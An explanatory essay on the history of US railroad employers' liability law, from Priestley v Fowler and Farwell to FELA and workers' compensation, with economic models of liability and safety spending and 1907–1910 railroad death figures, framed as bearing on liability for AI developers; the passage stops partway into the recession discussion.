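# Employer liability and railroad safety, and what liability rules would do to AI developers' safety spending

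## How the law treated injured railroad workers, and how it changed

Employers' liability law determines when an employer must pay for a worker's injury on the job. In the United States it developed around the railroads, whose workers brought the first such lawsuits in the 1830s and 1840s. Railroad work was still dangerous at the turn of the twentieth century, when accidents killed one employee in 300 each year and injured one in 50, according to the legal historian Witt in *Federal Employers' Liability Act (1908)*. For most of the nineteenth century the rules favoured the companies. An injured brakeman or engineer had to prove that the railroad was at fault, and even then the railroad could avoid payment through one of three defences. Legislatures gradually removed those defences between 1856 and 1939. The largest step for the railroads was the Federal Employers' Liability Act (FELA) of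 1908. In the years around it, the cost to a company of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to about $2,000.

Changes in the law made accidents more expensive for the railroads, a large and dangerous industry. How the railroads responded is relevant to legislators and courts now deciding whether AI developers should pay for the harm their systems cause, and under which rule. Whether the railroads spent more on safety as a result is disputed, and much of the dispute depends on exactly what the law changed and when.

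Under *negligence*, an injurer pays only if it took less than due care, the level of precaution that a court requires. Under *strict liability*, an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. *No-fault compensation* pays victims fixed amounts regardless of who was to blame, and is financed by employers, firms or a common fund. American railroads have always been liable to their workers under negligence, although the reforms changed much else.

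### What the worker had to prove

Under the common law, which judges build up case by case, an injured worker had to prove that his employer had failed to take due care and that this failure had caused the injury. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) lists what due care required of an employer: hiring enough suitable co-workers, making and enforcing rules, providing a safe workplace and safe equipment, and warning of dangers. A worker who proved his case could in theory recover lost wages, medical expenses and something for pain and suffering.

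In economic theory, due care means taking every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, with harm measured as the loss multiplied by its probability. Nineteenth-century judges relied more on custom to decide how much care was enough. In *Warner v. Erie Railroad* (1868), New York's highest court asked a railroad to inspect its equipment as often as was customary and with the customary tests, and refused to impose a duty of continuous monitoring (Ranney 2021, *The Burdens of All*). Employers themselves set the custom, so a railroad that inspected about as well as its neighbours had a good defence against a negligence claim, even where one more inspection would have been worth its cost.

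Suing was also difficult in practice. Witnesses often worked for the company and feared for their jobs, and a final judgment could take four years. Mary Conyngton, a government researcher who interviewed bereaved families in Pennsylvania, found that many thought it was useless to sue.

### The three defences

*Assumption of risk* is the defence that the worker knew the danger and accepted it with the job. It goes back to an English case, *Priestley v Fowler* (1837), in the Court of Exchequer. Thomas Fowler, a butcher, sent his servant Charles Priestley out in a van carrying so much mutton that the driver protested. The van broke down on the road and Priestley's thigh was broken. A jury awarded him £100, but the court overturned the award. Lord Abinger, its chief judge, warned that otherwise a footman could sue his master over a drunken coachman, and a servant could sue over the cook's dirty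 copper pans. He added that a servant could always "decline any service in which he reasonably apprehends injury to himself", and that Priestley must have known as well as Fowler whether the van was overloaded.

Under this reasoning, when a railroad man pointed out a hazard to his supervisor and then went on working, the courts took him to have dropped his objection and accepted the danger (Williams-Searle 2008, *Risk, Disability, and Citizenship*). Many courts softened this rule. Ranney notes that a worker whose employer had promised a repair could stay on for a reasonable time without assuming the risk, unless the hazard was obvious and imminent.

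The *fellow-servant rule* is the defence that an employer need not pay for an injury caused by a co-worker's carelessness. Lemuel Shaw, chief justice of Massachusetts, gave the leading American statement of the rule in *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842). Farwell was an engineer whose train ran off the track in October 1837 at a switch that a switchman had left in the wrong position. A wheel crushed his right hand. The company admitted the switchman's negligence for the sake of argument, and Shaw still held that it owed Farwell nothing.

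Shaw gave two reasons for the rule. First, Farwell earned two dollars a day, more than he had earned as a machinist, and the law would presume that the higher wage already paid him for the ordinary risks of the work, including careless colleagues. Second, Shaw thought the rule would make railroads safer. Each worker could watch the others, report misconduct and leave if the company did nothing, which Shaw thought would protect everyone better than a right to damages.

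Farwell's lawyers replied that an engineer at speed cannot watch a switchman down the track. Shaw answered that nobody could draw a workable line between a railroad's departments, and that in any case the exemption rested on the employment contract, regardless of what the worker could see. Witt, in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*, remarks that Shaw showed little interest in how workplaces actually ran or in how much workers' power to prevent accidents varied between them. The criticism seems fair, since the safety argument fails on the facts of the case. The rule also applied only to the company's own employees. Shaw accepted that railroads owed their passengers the strictest care, on the ground that the risk should fall on "those who can best guard against it", so a passenger on Farwell's train would have had a far stronger claim for an injury caused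 by the same switch.

Stein (2003), in *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence*, dates the English fellow-servant rule to a railway case of 1850. Lawyers long credited *Priestley* with this rule as well, but Stein finds no evidence that anyone at that trial raised a co-worker's negligence.

Under the defence of *contributory negligence*, an employer owed nothing to a worker whose own carelessness, however slight, had contributed to his injury. In Fishback and Kantor's example, a motorman, the driver of a powered car, takes a turn too fast and hits a wall. Even if his employer had also neglected the brakes, the motorman would receive nothing, because courts did not weigh one party's fault against the other's. They made an exception for emergencies. A man who had only a moment to decide whether to jump from a train before a collision did not lose his claim by choosing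 wrongly.

### What families received

Most claims ended in a private settlement or no payment, so court reports are a poor guide to what accidents cost employers. In a 1909–10 survey in Minnesota, 89 percent of fatal cases never went through the courts. Several states sent investigators to ask families what they had received. Fishback and Kantor pooled these surveys with a few similar ones, and the combined data cover deaths outside the railroads in New York, Pennsylvania, Virginia, Minnesota and Illinois.

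About 44 percent of the families received nothing from the employer. The average payment, including families who received nothing, was 0.56 of a year's earnings. A dead man's lost future wages were worth ten to twenty years' earnings, depending on the discount rate, so employers on average paid roughly 3 to 6 percent of the lost income. In Minnesota nearly 9 percent of families received more than four years' earnings, or roughly $2,000, but the share was below 1 percent in the other three samples for which Fishback and Kantor give a full distribution. They compare the system to a lottery. In their Pennsylvania sample, two-thirds of the families had expenses from the accident that exceeded what the employer paid.

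A negligence system that worked perfectly would still have turned away at least half of the claimants, because surveys from the period attributed between 0.2 and 47.8 percent of accidents to the employer. The share who received nothing is therefore not enough to show that the law was failing by its own standard. The size of the payments is stronger evidence, since even families with a good case seldom received anything near the lost wages.

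The legal rules affected what employers paid, at least for deaths, even though few cases reached a judge. In James Croyle's study of the Minnesota data, cited by Fishback and Kantor, employers paid the family $1,104 more when the investigators thought the employer negligent. A finding that the death came from a normal hazard of the work, which should have triggered assumption of risk, lowered the payment by only $56, a difference that could easily be chance. At a Virginia coal company, the median payment for a death was about $200 higher when the company's own lawyers thought it might be liable. People settled according to what they expected a court to do, so a change in the defences could raise costs even for an employer that never went to trial. None of these surveys covers railroad deaths, and railroads may have paid on a different scale.

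### State laws and the federal act of 1906

The states made the first reforms by passing *employers' liability laws*, which kept negligence as the test but removed or limited the employer's defences. Georgia passed a narrow one for train operators in 1856. In 1862, Iowa made railroads liable to their employees for the neglect of the company's agents, which in effect ended the fellow-servant rule there. Wisconsin and Kansas passed similar laws in 1874. Ranney attributes these Midwestern laws largely to resentment of the railroads over lost public subsidies and freight rates. After Britain passed a broader act in 1880, four states copied it and about nineteen other states and territories wrote their own versions by 1910.

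Most of these laws made only limited changes. Justice Louis Brandeis of the U.S. Supreme Court (1917) later surveyed the defences that railroads could still use against injured workers in 1906. Five states had completely abolished the fellow-servant rule for railroad workers, while 25 states or territories kept it in full or nearly so. Fourteen had softened assumption of risk. He found only one state, Georgia, that had changed the contributory negligence rule by statute, though Ranney adds that Florida copied Georgia's law in 1887.

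Congress passed its first employers' liability act on June 11, 1906, under pressure from the railway unions and President Theodore Roosevelt. The act abolished the fellow-servant rule for employees of interstate railroads and other common carriers. It also let a careless worker recover reduced damages, but only if his negligence was slight and the employer's was "gross in comparison". The railroads challenged the act, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them on January 6, 1908, in the *Employers' Liability Cases*. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states, but the act covered every employee of an interstate railroad, including those injured on purely local business, whom Congress had no power to cover. The Court found that it could not separate the valid parts from the invalid ones, so it struck down the whole act. The opinion gave reformers some encouragement about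 the liability rules themselves, since it referred to earlier decisions upholding similar state laws.

The act was short-lived, but it prompted a burst of state legislation. By Brandeis's count, Arkansas, Nevada, Oklahoma and South Dakota abolished the fellow-servant rule for railroads in 1907, and California, Nebraska, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin largely abolished it. Several states also relaxed contributory negligence that year. Any estimate of the 1908 federal law's effect on accident figures has to account for the states that had already changed their rules, including Georgia and Kansas, which had made part of the change decades earlier.

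### What FELA changed

Congress passed the second act, FELA, on April 22, 1908. It fixed the constitutional flaw by limiting coverage to workers injured while employed in interstate commerce and to railroad workers in the District of Columbia and the territories. The Supreme Court upheld it in the *Second Employers' Liability Cases* (1912).

FELA abolished the fellow-servant rule for these workers. A railroad now had to pay whenever the negligence of any of its officers, agents or employees caused a worker's injury or death, even if only "in part". Farwell would have had a case under FELA because the railroad would have been liable for the switchman's negligence.

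Contributory negligence gave way to *comparative negligence*, the rule that the victim's carelessness reduces the payment in proportion and does not bar it. The test of slight and gross fault from 1906 was gone. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seaboard Air Line Railway v. Tilghman* (1915) explained, the worker's damages bear the same relation to his full loss as the railroad's negligence bears to the negligence of both together:

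payment = full loss × railroad's share of the combined negligence

If a jury valued a worker's loss at $10,000 and found him 30 percent at fault, he received $7,000. Under the old rule he would have received nothing. Even if he was 80 percent at fault, he still received $2,000. Wisconsin's 1907 railroad law was less generous, because it let a worker recover only if the railroad's negligence was greater than his own.

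FELA kept the assumption-of-risk defense except where the railroad had broken a federal safety statute and the breach had contributed to the injury. In all other cases, railroads could still argue, and did, that the worker had known the danger and stayed on the job. Of the 93 FELA cases before the Supreme Court in its October 1915 term, 24 raised the issue.

FELA also voided contracts meant to exempt a railroad from the act. Many railroads ran relief funds for injured workers, and a worker who accepted the benefits often gave up his right to sue. After 1908 he could accept the benefits and still sue, though the railroad could deduct from any damages what it had paid into the fund for him.

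Throughout these changes, workers still had to prove negligence. The railroad owed nothing if a boiler burst despite every reasonable inspection, or if a worker had a fall that nobody could have foreseen. Brandeis called FELA liability "merely a penalty for wrong doing" and thought the act only restored the old principle of fault by removing its exceptions. The deciding question in 52 of those 93 cases was whether there was any evidence that the railroad had been negligent. Employers still win a fair number of suits on such grounds. Witt cites a 1990 estimate that as many as 26 percent of FELA lawsuits ended in their favour.

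FELA came close to strict liability when a railroad had broken a safety statute, such as the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which set rules on couplers and brakes. If the breach had helped cause the injury, the railroad could not argue that the worker had assumed the risk, and his damages could not be reduced for his own carelessness. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in 1914 to a breach that was only part of the cause. In such cases the worker had to prove little more than the breach and its part in his injury, and the railroad could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful in other respects. The heaviest liability therefore applied to railroads that had failed to take precautions Congress had already named.

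It is not clear that many people in 1908 thought of employers' liability as a way to prevent accidents. Brandeis reviewed eleven years of annual reports, up to December 1908, from the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. In them, the commission discussed casualties at length and urged Congress to legislate on safety appliances, working hours, signals and inspection, but never mentioned employers' liability. This is evidence about what officials expected of the law, but not about how railroads responded to the bills.

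### Workers' compensation, and why the railroads stayed outside it

While Congress was reforming negligence law, the states began to replace it for work accidents with *workers' compensation*, which pays for work injuries regardless of fault. An injured employee files a claim with a state board and, if the injury arose out of the job, is paid on a fixed schedule. The schedule covers medical costs and, in many states, half to two-thirds of the weekly wage up to a ceiling. The employee doesn't have to prove fault, and the employer can't use the three defences. In return, the payments are usually well below what a jury would give a worker who won. Payments for a death still far exceeded the old settlements. Fishback and Kantor value them at two to eight years' earnings, depending on the state, compared with an earlier average of about half a year.

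Germany had created such a system in 1884. New York passed the first modern American compensation law in 1910, but the state's highest court struck it down in 1911 in a case against a railroad. Voters then amended the state constitution, and the legislature passed a new version in 1913. By then other states had passed their own laws. Witt counts 39 states with compensation laws by the end of the decade.

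Interstate railroad workers were left out of state workers' compensation because of a 1917 Supreme Court decision, *New York Central Railroad v. Winfield*. James Winfield was injured while working for the railroad in New York and won an award under the state's compensation law. The railroad had not been negligent, so FELA gave him nothing, and the Supreme Court held that he could not keep the state award either. The majority reasoned that Congress had decided railroads should pay for injuries in interstate commerce only when they were negligent, and that the country needed one rule for all states. Brandeis dissented, arguing that FELA dealt with liability for wrongs, while compensation was a form of insurance that Congress had never shown any wish to forbid. If his view had prevailed, railroads in states with compensation laws would have paid something for nearly every injury. Instead, they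 paid nothing for accidents without negligence and faced juries for the rest.

Historians differ on whether railroad workers preferred suing for damages to receiving fixed compensation. Williams-Searle argues that the men saw themselves as skilled risk-takers, closer to soldiers than to factory hands, and disliked a schedule that priced a lost limb like a machine part. Witt reports that in 1912 many railroad unions supported a compensation scheme and the employers resisted it. The companies came to prefer compensation once workers began to win regularly before juries, and the unions now defend FELA, partly by arguing that the threat of damages keeps railroads careful.

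The last large change was an amendment on August 11, 1939. The 1908 act had covered workers only while their work was directly part of interstate commerce, so a worker might lose its protection during a task such as repairing an engine. Of the 93 cases in the 1915 term, 37 had involved disputes over this limit. The U.S. Code (1958) records a new paragraph that defined employees to include nearly everyone who worked for an interstate railroad. The amendment also abolished assumption of risk altogether. A railroad can still argue that it took due care or did not cause the injury, and can still ask the jury to reduce the damages for the worker's own carelessness.

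## What economic theory predicts about liability and safety spending

The economic historian Aldrich (2001) estimates in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that the cost of a railroad worker's death rose from "perhaps $200" to $2,000. Both figures are round, and the lower one roughly fits the surveys of deaths outside the railroads. The higher one was about four years' earnings, still only between a fifth and two-fifths of the wages the worker's family lost.

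In theory, a tenfold rise in what an employer pays for a worker's death could increase safety spending a great deal, a little, or not at all, depending on the liability rule and the cost of the next precaution.

### The accident model

John Brown published the first formal economic model of accident law in 1973, as *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* notes. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the standard version. A firm spends x on safety. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm h. The total cost to society is the safety spending plus the expected harm:

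x + p(x)h

The best level of spending, written x*, minimizes the sum of safety spending and harm. Below x*, another dollar of safety would prevent more than a dollar of harm, and above x* it would prevent less. Due care in the economic sense means spending x*.

The firm chooses its safety spending, x, to minimise its own costs, which are x plus whatever it expects to pay for accidents. Under strict liability it pays for every accident. If courts set the payment equal to the harm, h, the firm's expected costs are x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident. This is also the total expected cost to society, so the firm spends the socially optimal amount, x*.

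Under negligence, a firm that spends x* owes nothing, so it has no reason to spend more. A firm that spends less than x* is liable, and its costs are x + p(x)h. This is at least x* + p(x*)h, which is at least x*. The firm therefore does best by spending exactly x*. Both rules lead to the same precautions as long as damages equal the harm and courts know what x* is.

Courts need much more information to apply negligence than strict liability. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm, because the firm weighs the precautions itself. Under negligence, the court must also work out x* and find out what the firm did. If the court can't observe a precaution, it can't include it in due care, and the firm has no legal reason to take it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) gives the example of research. If courts don't consider how much a firm spends on developing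 safer technology, the firm will spend too little on it under negligence. Under strict liability, the firm would save money on every accident that the research prevented.

The model also implies that if the rule worked perfectly, every firm would take due care and courts would never find anyone negligent. Railroad workers regularly won FELA suits, so at least one of the model's assumptions did not hold.

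### A railroad with two safety packages

Suppose a railroad expects eight of its workers to die each year. Safety package A costs $3,000 a year and prevents two of the deaths, or $1,500 per death prevented. Package B costs another $10,000 a year and prevents two more, or $5,000 per death prevented. If the harm from each death is $8,000, about sixteen years' earnings, both packages cost less than the harm they prevent, so due care means buying both. Four workers would still die each year.

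The table shows the railroad's yearly spending on safety plus its payments for deaths. The packages are invented, but the payment figures of $200 and $2,000 come from Aldrich.

| Rule and payment per death | Neither package | A only | A and B | Railroad buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, $200 | $1,600 | $4,200 | $13,800 | Neither |
| Strict liability, $2,000 | $16,000 | $15,000 | $21,000 | A only |
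| Strict liability, $8,000 | $64,000 | $51,000 | $45,000 | Both |
| Negligence, $2,000, careless firm pays for all remaining deaths | $16,000 | $15,000 | $13,000 | Both |
| Negligence, $2,000, careless firm pays only for deaths that due care would have prevented | $8,000 | $7,000 | $13,000 | A only |
| No-fault fund with a flat levy | Levy | Levy + $3,000 | Levy + $13,000 | Neither |

If the railroad pays $200 for each death, package A would cost $3,000 and save it $400 in payments, so paying for the deaths is cheaper than preventing them. A negligence rule would not change this, because even paying for all eight deaths would cost the railroad only $1,600.

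If the railroad must pay $2,000 per death under strict liability, each package saves it $4,000 by preventing two deaths. Package A costs less than that and B costs more, so the railroad buys only A, and deaths fall from eight to six. How far deaths fall depends on which precautions cost between $200 and $2,000 per death prevented. If A had cost $5,000, raising the payment tenfold from $200 to $2,000 would have left deaths at eight. At $8,000 per death, the payment equals the harm. B then saves $16,000, which is more than it costs, so the railroad buys both packages.

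Under negligence with damages of $2,000 a death, the result depends on which deaths a careless railroad must pay for. Suppose it must pay for all six if it fails to take due care. Buying B for $10,000 would then save it $12,000 in damages, because B prevents two deaths and frees the railroad from paying for the other four. The railroad would buy B at any payment above about $1,667 a death, roughly a fifth of the harm. Low damages can therefore lead to more safety spending under negligence than under strict liability, because the railroad owes no damages if it meets the standard.

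Now suppose that a careless railroad pays only for the deaths that due care would have prevented, which is four deaths if it buys neither package and two if it buys only A. At $2,000 a death, adding B saves $4,000 in damages, the same as under strict liability, so the railroad stops at A. Shavell points out that a firm would still take due care under this narrower reading, but his result assumes that damages equal the full harm. At $8,000 a death, the railroad would buy both packages, because they cost $13,000 together, while A alone would cost $19,000 including damages.

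As written, FELA was closer to the narrower reading, since a worker had to show that the railroad's negligence had at least partly caused his injury. Shavell uses the broader reading in his analysis because courts often know too little to work out what would have happened with due care. The model's prediction for FELA therefore lies between "A only" and "both".

Aldrich's figure adds another uncertainty, because it appears to be an average over all deaths. If railroads settled most claims for about $2,000 whether or not they had taken due care, then FELA, although a negligence law, would have worked much like strict liability with damages of about $2,000, and the railroad would have bought only A.

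A no-fault fund with a flat levy charges the railroad the same amount however many of its workers die. Neither package reduces the levy, so the railroad buys neither, even if the fund pays each family the full $8,000. This is an extreme case of *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears more of the loss. Aldrich describes something similar under early workers' compensation. Small companies paid much the same insurance premium whatever their accident rate, and he thinks the new laws therefore had little effect on their safety.

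*Experience rating*, which sets an insured firm's premium by its own accident record, restores the incentive. If the levy rose by $2,000 with each death, the railroad would face the same choice as under strict liability at $2,000 and would buy A. Ordinary liability insurance works similarly. When an insurer can see what precautions a firm takes, it can charge a premium equal to the expected payments, so the firm saves on premiums whenever it reduces the risk. When the insurer can't see them, Shavell expects the firm to buy only partial cover, which leaves the firm some reason to be careful.

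### The harm that remains after due care

With both packages in place, the four remaining deaths cause $32,000 of harm a year. Under strict liability at $8,000 a death, the railroad pays this amount. Under negligence, the families bear the loss, and the railroad's only safety-related cost is the $13,000 for the packages.

The liability rule also affects how many trains the railroad runs. Suppose it could carry a quarter more traffic with the same level of care. The extra trains would earn $6,000 before any accident costs, but they would require another $3,250 in safety spending and kill one more worker a year. Under negligence, the railroad would gain $2,750, so it runs the trains. Under strict liability, it would also owe $8,000 for the death and lose $5,250, so it doesn't run them. Not running them is better for society because the death costs $8,000 whoever bears the loss.

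Shavell first developed this argument in his 1980 article. The socially best level of activity is the point where the firm's benefit from one more unit falls to x* + p(x*)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm that care doesn't prevent. Under negligence, the firm expands until that benefit falls to x*. In a competitive market, freight rates would then leave out the cost of the remaining harm, so they would be too low and shippers would send too much by rail.

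The gap is p(x*)h, so the argument matters most for activities that stay dangerous even when firms are very careful. Courts could close the gap by ruling on how much a firm should operate, but Shavell doubts that judges could decide how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce. Courts could instead set due care above x*. That would waste some money on precautions, but it would also discourage some of the activity by making it more expensive.

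American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as the use of explosives. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. That requirement would have excluded railroads, which were dangerous but ran nearly everywhere.

The activity argument applies fully to a *third party*, meaning someone who is harmed but has no contract with the firm. A railroad worker can, at least in principle, ask for higher pay in return for the risk of injury, but a pedestrian can't charge a taxi driver for the risk of being run over.

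### Wages that already price the risk

Lemuel Shaw had presumed in *Farwell* that an engineer's wage already paid him for the ordinary dangers of the work. Shavell puts the same idea into an equation. Workers can earn some wage elsewhere, and they will take a dangerous job only if it pays that much after subtracting the accident losses they expect to bear themselves:

wage = wage available elsewhere + expected loss that the worker bears

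Suppose the railroad in the example has 2,400 workers, so that its eight deaths match the national rate of one in 300. When it pays $200 for a death, the family bears the other $7,800, and the expected loss is $26 a year for each worker. When it pays $2,000, the family bears $6,000 and the expected loss is $20. Wages then fall by $6 a worker, or $14,400 in total, which equals the increase in the railroad's payments for deaths, from $1,600 to $16,000. This is a *wage offset*, a fall in wages that shifts some or all of the cost of higher accident benefits back to workers. Here it shifts the whole cost, though offsets measured in practice may be only partial.

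How the offset affects safety depends on what workers know. If they know the death rate on each railroad, a safer line can attract men at lower wages. Every death then costs the railroad $8,000 in payments to the family and higher wages combined. The railroad buys both packages whatever its liability, even if it has none, so FELA makes no difference to safety.

If workers know only the average death rate across railroads, a railroad that buys package A can't pay its men any less for it, because they can't tell that it has become safer. It therefore compares the cost of the packages only with its payments to families, and the rise from $200 to $2,000 affects its decisions just as it would without any wage adjustment. Yet wages across the industry could still fall by the full $6, so a drop in wages after a reform doesn't show that the reform failed to improve safety. Evidence that the safer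 railroads had already been paying lower wages for the same work would show that.

The second assumption seems more realistic for railroad workers around 1900. According to Aldrich, even national accident statistics did not appear until 1889–90. A brakeman looking for work could hardly have compared companies' death rates, though he may have heard which lines had a bad reputation.

Shavell concludes that courts should not allow the defence of assumption of risk in this case. Customers who know the average danger of a product and buy it anyway have accepted the risk, but firms still take too little care because no single firm gains from being safer. He treats employees as essentially the same as customers. By this reasoning, Congress was right to abolish the defence for railroads in 1939, and Shaw's presumption fails even if the wage premium he had in mind was real.

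If workers misjudge even the average risk, wages won't accurately reflect the harm that still occurs when the railroad takes due care. Workers who underrate the danger accept too little extra pay, so labour is too cheap and the railroad runs too many trains. In Shavell's model, only strict liability solves this, because fully compensated workers don't need to know the risk. He adds that this holds only for losses that money can fully compensate for. Under any liability rule, a worker who underrates his chance of being killed will take more risk than he would want to.

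### Careful workers and the fellow-servant rule

The model so far assumes that only the railroad can prevent accidents, but workers can prevent some too. If injured workers are fully compensated however they behave, the model predicts moral hazard, with workers taking no care at all. Taken literally, that is absurd for a man coupling railroad cars. Shavell himself says that fear of injury does more than fear of a lawsuit to make motorists drive safely. Moral hazard is more plausible for minor injuries, and for how long a man stays off work, than for deaths.

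A defence based on the victim's own carelessness removes the problem in the model, because a worker must then take due care to be sure of collecting damages. Both contributory negligence and the milder comparative negligence do this. The two rules differ only when both sides have been careless, which never happens in the model if courts judge care accurately and damages equal the harm, because both sides then take due care. Taken strictly, the model predicts that FELA's switch from contributory to comparative negligence would leave everyone's precautions unchanged. The switch had its practical effect in cases the model leaves out, where a careless railroad had injured a careless worker. Under the old rule, the railroad owed that worker nothing.

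The fellow-servant rule also has an economic defence. William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1987 that it promoted safety by giving workers a reason to report dangerous colleagues, as Fishback and Kantor explain. Shaw had made the same argument in 1842. Posner (1989), writing as a federal appeals judge in *Pomer v. Schoolman*, explains how the rule was supposed to work. It protected an employer from paying for a co-worker's carelessness, but the employer remained liable for its own. Once someone had reported a careless switchman, the company was itself negligent if it failed to discipline or dismiss him, and it would have to pay the next man he injured. A worker could therefore protect himself by reporting. Without the rule, he could claim from the company whether or not anyone had reported the switchman, so he would have had less reason to speak up.

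The argument has some force for men who worked side by side, since they saw things that no manager saw. It has much less for men in different departments, as Farwell's lawyers had objected, and some courts, including the Supreme Court of Illinois, limited the rule to workers in the same department. *Pomer* shows how hard the watching could be even at close range. Karl Pomer, a truck driver with little farm experience, lost both legs in a corn-picking machine on his first day at the harvest. Posner doubted that he could have judged whether the man operating it was working safely. (Pomer lost anyway, because the jury did not find the operator negligent.)

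Reporting was also risky. Fishback and Kantor point out that a worker who reported even his own injury risked his job, because he might mark himself as accident-prone or a malcontent. A worker who complained to a foreman about a colleague presumably ran similar risks, and he could not make the company act. The rule also gave him little extra reason to complain. A man working next to a careless brakeman already feared for his life, and the rule added only the loss of a claim that seldom paid much.

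The employer's incentives weaken the defence further. If a company becomes liable only after it learns that a worker is careless, it has a reason not to find out. Making it liable for its employees' carelessness whether or not it knew removes that reason. Shavell gives two general grounds for such liability, that the firm often knows better than its employees how to reduce the risk and that employees usually can't pay for the harm they cause. Both fit railroads well. A switchman who owned almost nothing had little to fear from a lawsuit, whereas the railroad could train him, supervise him or install better switches.

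Fishback and Kantor note that Landes and Posner did not formally model workers' limited information or the cost of going to court. The ranking of the liability rules depends heavily on such costs, so Fishback and Kantor doubt that theory alone can show which rule would have worked best.

### Court errors, unpaid claims and firms that cannot pay

Courts sometimes misjudge how careful a firm was. Shavell shows that if the errors are small, a firm under negligence tends to take more than due care, because a little extra spending makes it less likely to be wrongly found negligent. Larger errors can have the opposite effect when damages are low. In the example, a railroad that buys both packages spends $13,000. If courts wrongly blame it for one in four of the remaining deaths, it pays another $2,000 and is no better off than with package A alone. If they wrongly blame it for more than that, it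 drops package B.

Courts can also set the negligence standard too low, as nineteenth-century judges could when they relied on custom. If the neighbouring lines all buy A but not B, a court that follows custom will treat A as enough. The railroad then spends $3,000 and owes nothing, so it has no reason to buy B even if damages rise to $8,000 or $80,000. Under strict liability with damages of $8,000, it would buy both, whatever its neighbours did.

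Unpaid claims weaken the incentive to spend on safety under either rule. If 44 percent of families went unpaid, as in the state surveys, a railroad strictly liable for $8,000 per death would pay $4,480 on average. That is less than the $5,000 that B costs for each death prevented, so the railroad would buy only A. To restore the incentive, courts would have to divide the harm by the share of families who are paid, awarding about $14,300 to each family that collects.

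Some claims go unpaid because suing costs too much. In Shavell's example, a victim who has lost $100 would have to spend $200 on a lawsuit, so he doesn't sue. The injurer knows this and doesn't spend the $1 that would have cut the chance of an accident from 100% to 1%. Lawsuits would be worthwhile overall because the threat of them would lead the injurer to take this precaution, but no individual victim has a reason to sue.

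A *judgment-proof firm* is one whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, so it can't pay for all of that harm. Suppose a small railroad runs the same risks as the one in the example but has only $20,000 that victims could claim. At $8,000 a death, even the four deaths that remain after both packages would cost $32,000. Under strict liability, its owners lose everything whether four men die or eight, so they gain nothing by buying either package. Under negligence, they can buy both packages for $13,000, owe no damages and keep the other $7,000. Negligence therefore gives a firm with limited assets a reason to take care in some cases where strict liability does not. If the owners had only $10,000, they couldn't afford due care, and negligence wouldn't give them a reason to take it either.

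A large railroad whose workers died a few at a time could usually pay damages, so inability to pay matters less for the history of FELA than for firms that might cause one very large loss, possibly including AI developers. Such firms also have little reason to insure themselves fully. Shavell gives the case of a person with $10,000 who faces a possible liability of $100,000. Most of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses that he could never have been made to bear. A tax on risk can work better than damages after an accident. A firm with $100,000 can't pay for a $1 million accident, but if the chance of the accident is 1 percent, it can pay the expected loss of $10,000 as a tax in advance, and it will take precautions if they lower the tax.

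## Railroad deaths and injuries before and after 1908

In 1907, the last full year before FELA, about 2.5 of every thousand American railroad workers died on the job. The rate fell to 1.8 in 1908, the year Congress passed the act, but a recession explains most of that drop. The rate was down to 1.0 by 1923 and 0.5 by 1931, and this longer decline has several possible causes besides the new liability.

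### Two counts of the same deaths

These rates come from *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*, a chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of Congress. The chapter's early figures are from the accident bulletins of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). The ICC also published annual statistics, and *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald 1993) gives the deaths from that series. The table divides both counts by the same workforce figures.

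| Year | Workers | Deaths (Office of Technology Assessment) | Per thousand workers | Deaths (McDonald) | Per thousand workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 1,672,000 | 4,218 | 2.5 | 4,534 | 2.7 |
| 1908 | 1,436,000 | 2,514 | 1.8 | 3,405 | 2.4 |
| 1909 | 1,503,000 | 2,843 | 1.9 | 2,610 | 1.7 |
| 1910 | 1,699,000 | 3,778 | 2.2 | 3,382 | 2.0 |
| 1923 | 1,879,770 | 1,836 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 1931 | 1,278,175 | 615 | 0.5 | – | – |

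Deaths fall sharply and then rise again in both series, but the figures for 1908 differ by almost 900 deaths. Most of this gap probably arises because the two series cover different dates. The Interstate Commerce Commission's statistical year ended on June 30, and its *Accident bulletin* (1908) for April to June of that year includes the tables for the twelve months just ended. The annual figure for 1908 therefore covers July 1907 to June 1908.

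The lower figure seems to cover the calendar year. A newspaper report from the time, *Remarkable Decrease in Railroad Fatalities*, put employee deaths in calendar 1908 at about 2,535 and reported 1,932 fewer deaths of employees and passengers than in 1907. The Office of Technology Assessment's figures are 2,514 and 1,938, which are too close to the newspaper's to be a coincidence. Some smaller differences would remain even if the dates matched, because the annual reports and the monthly reports behind the bulletins were "not in all respects comparable", as the ICC warned in its statistics for 1903, excerpted in *Railway Accidents*.

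FELA became law on April 22, 1908. In the annual series, only the last ten weeks of the year to June 1908 came after the act, but deaths fell by 1,129, or a quarter, from the year before. The act can't have caused much of that fall unless railroads had changed their practices in advance. They had some reason to, since several states had tightened their own laws in 1907. But Congress's first employers' liability act had been law since June 1906, and more workers died in the year to June 1907 than in any other year of the annual series from 1907 to 1916. (Railroads were challenging that act in court and may have expected to win.) In the calendar-year series, about eight months of 1908 came after FELA, so the dates alone don't rule it out as a cause.

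### The recession of 1907–08

The recession left the railroads with much less to carry. Thirty-four regional associations that tracked freight cars counted 31.9 million cars handled in 1907, 27.6 million in 1908 and 32.6 million in 1909. The railroad workforce shrank by 14 percent between 1907 and 1908.

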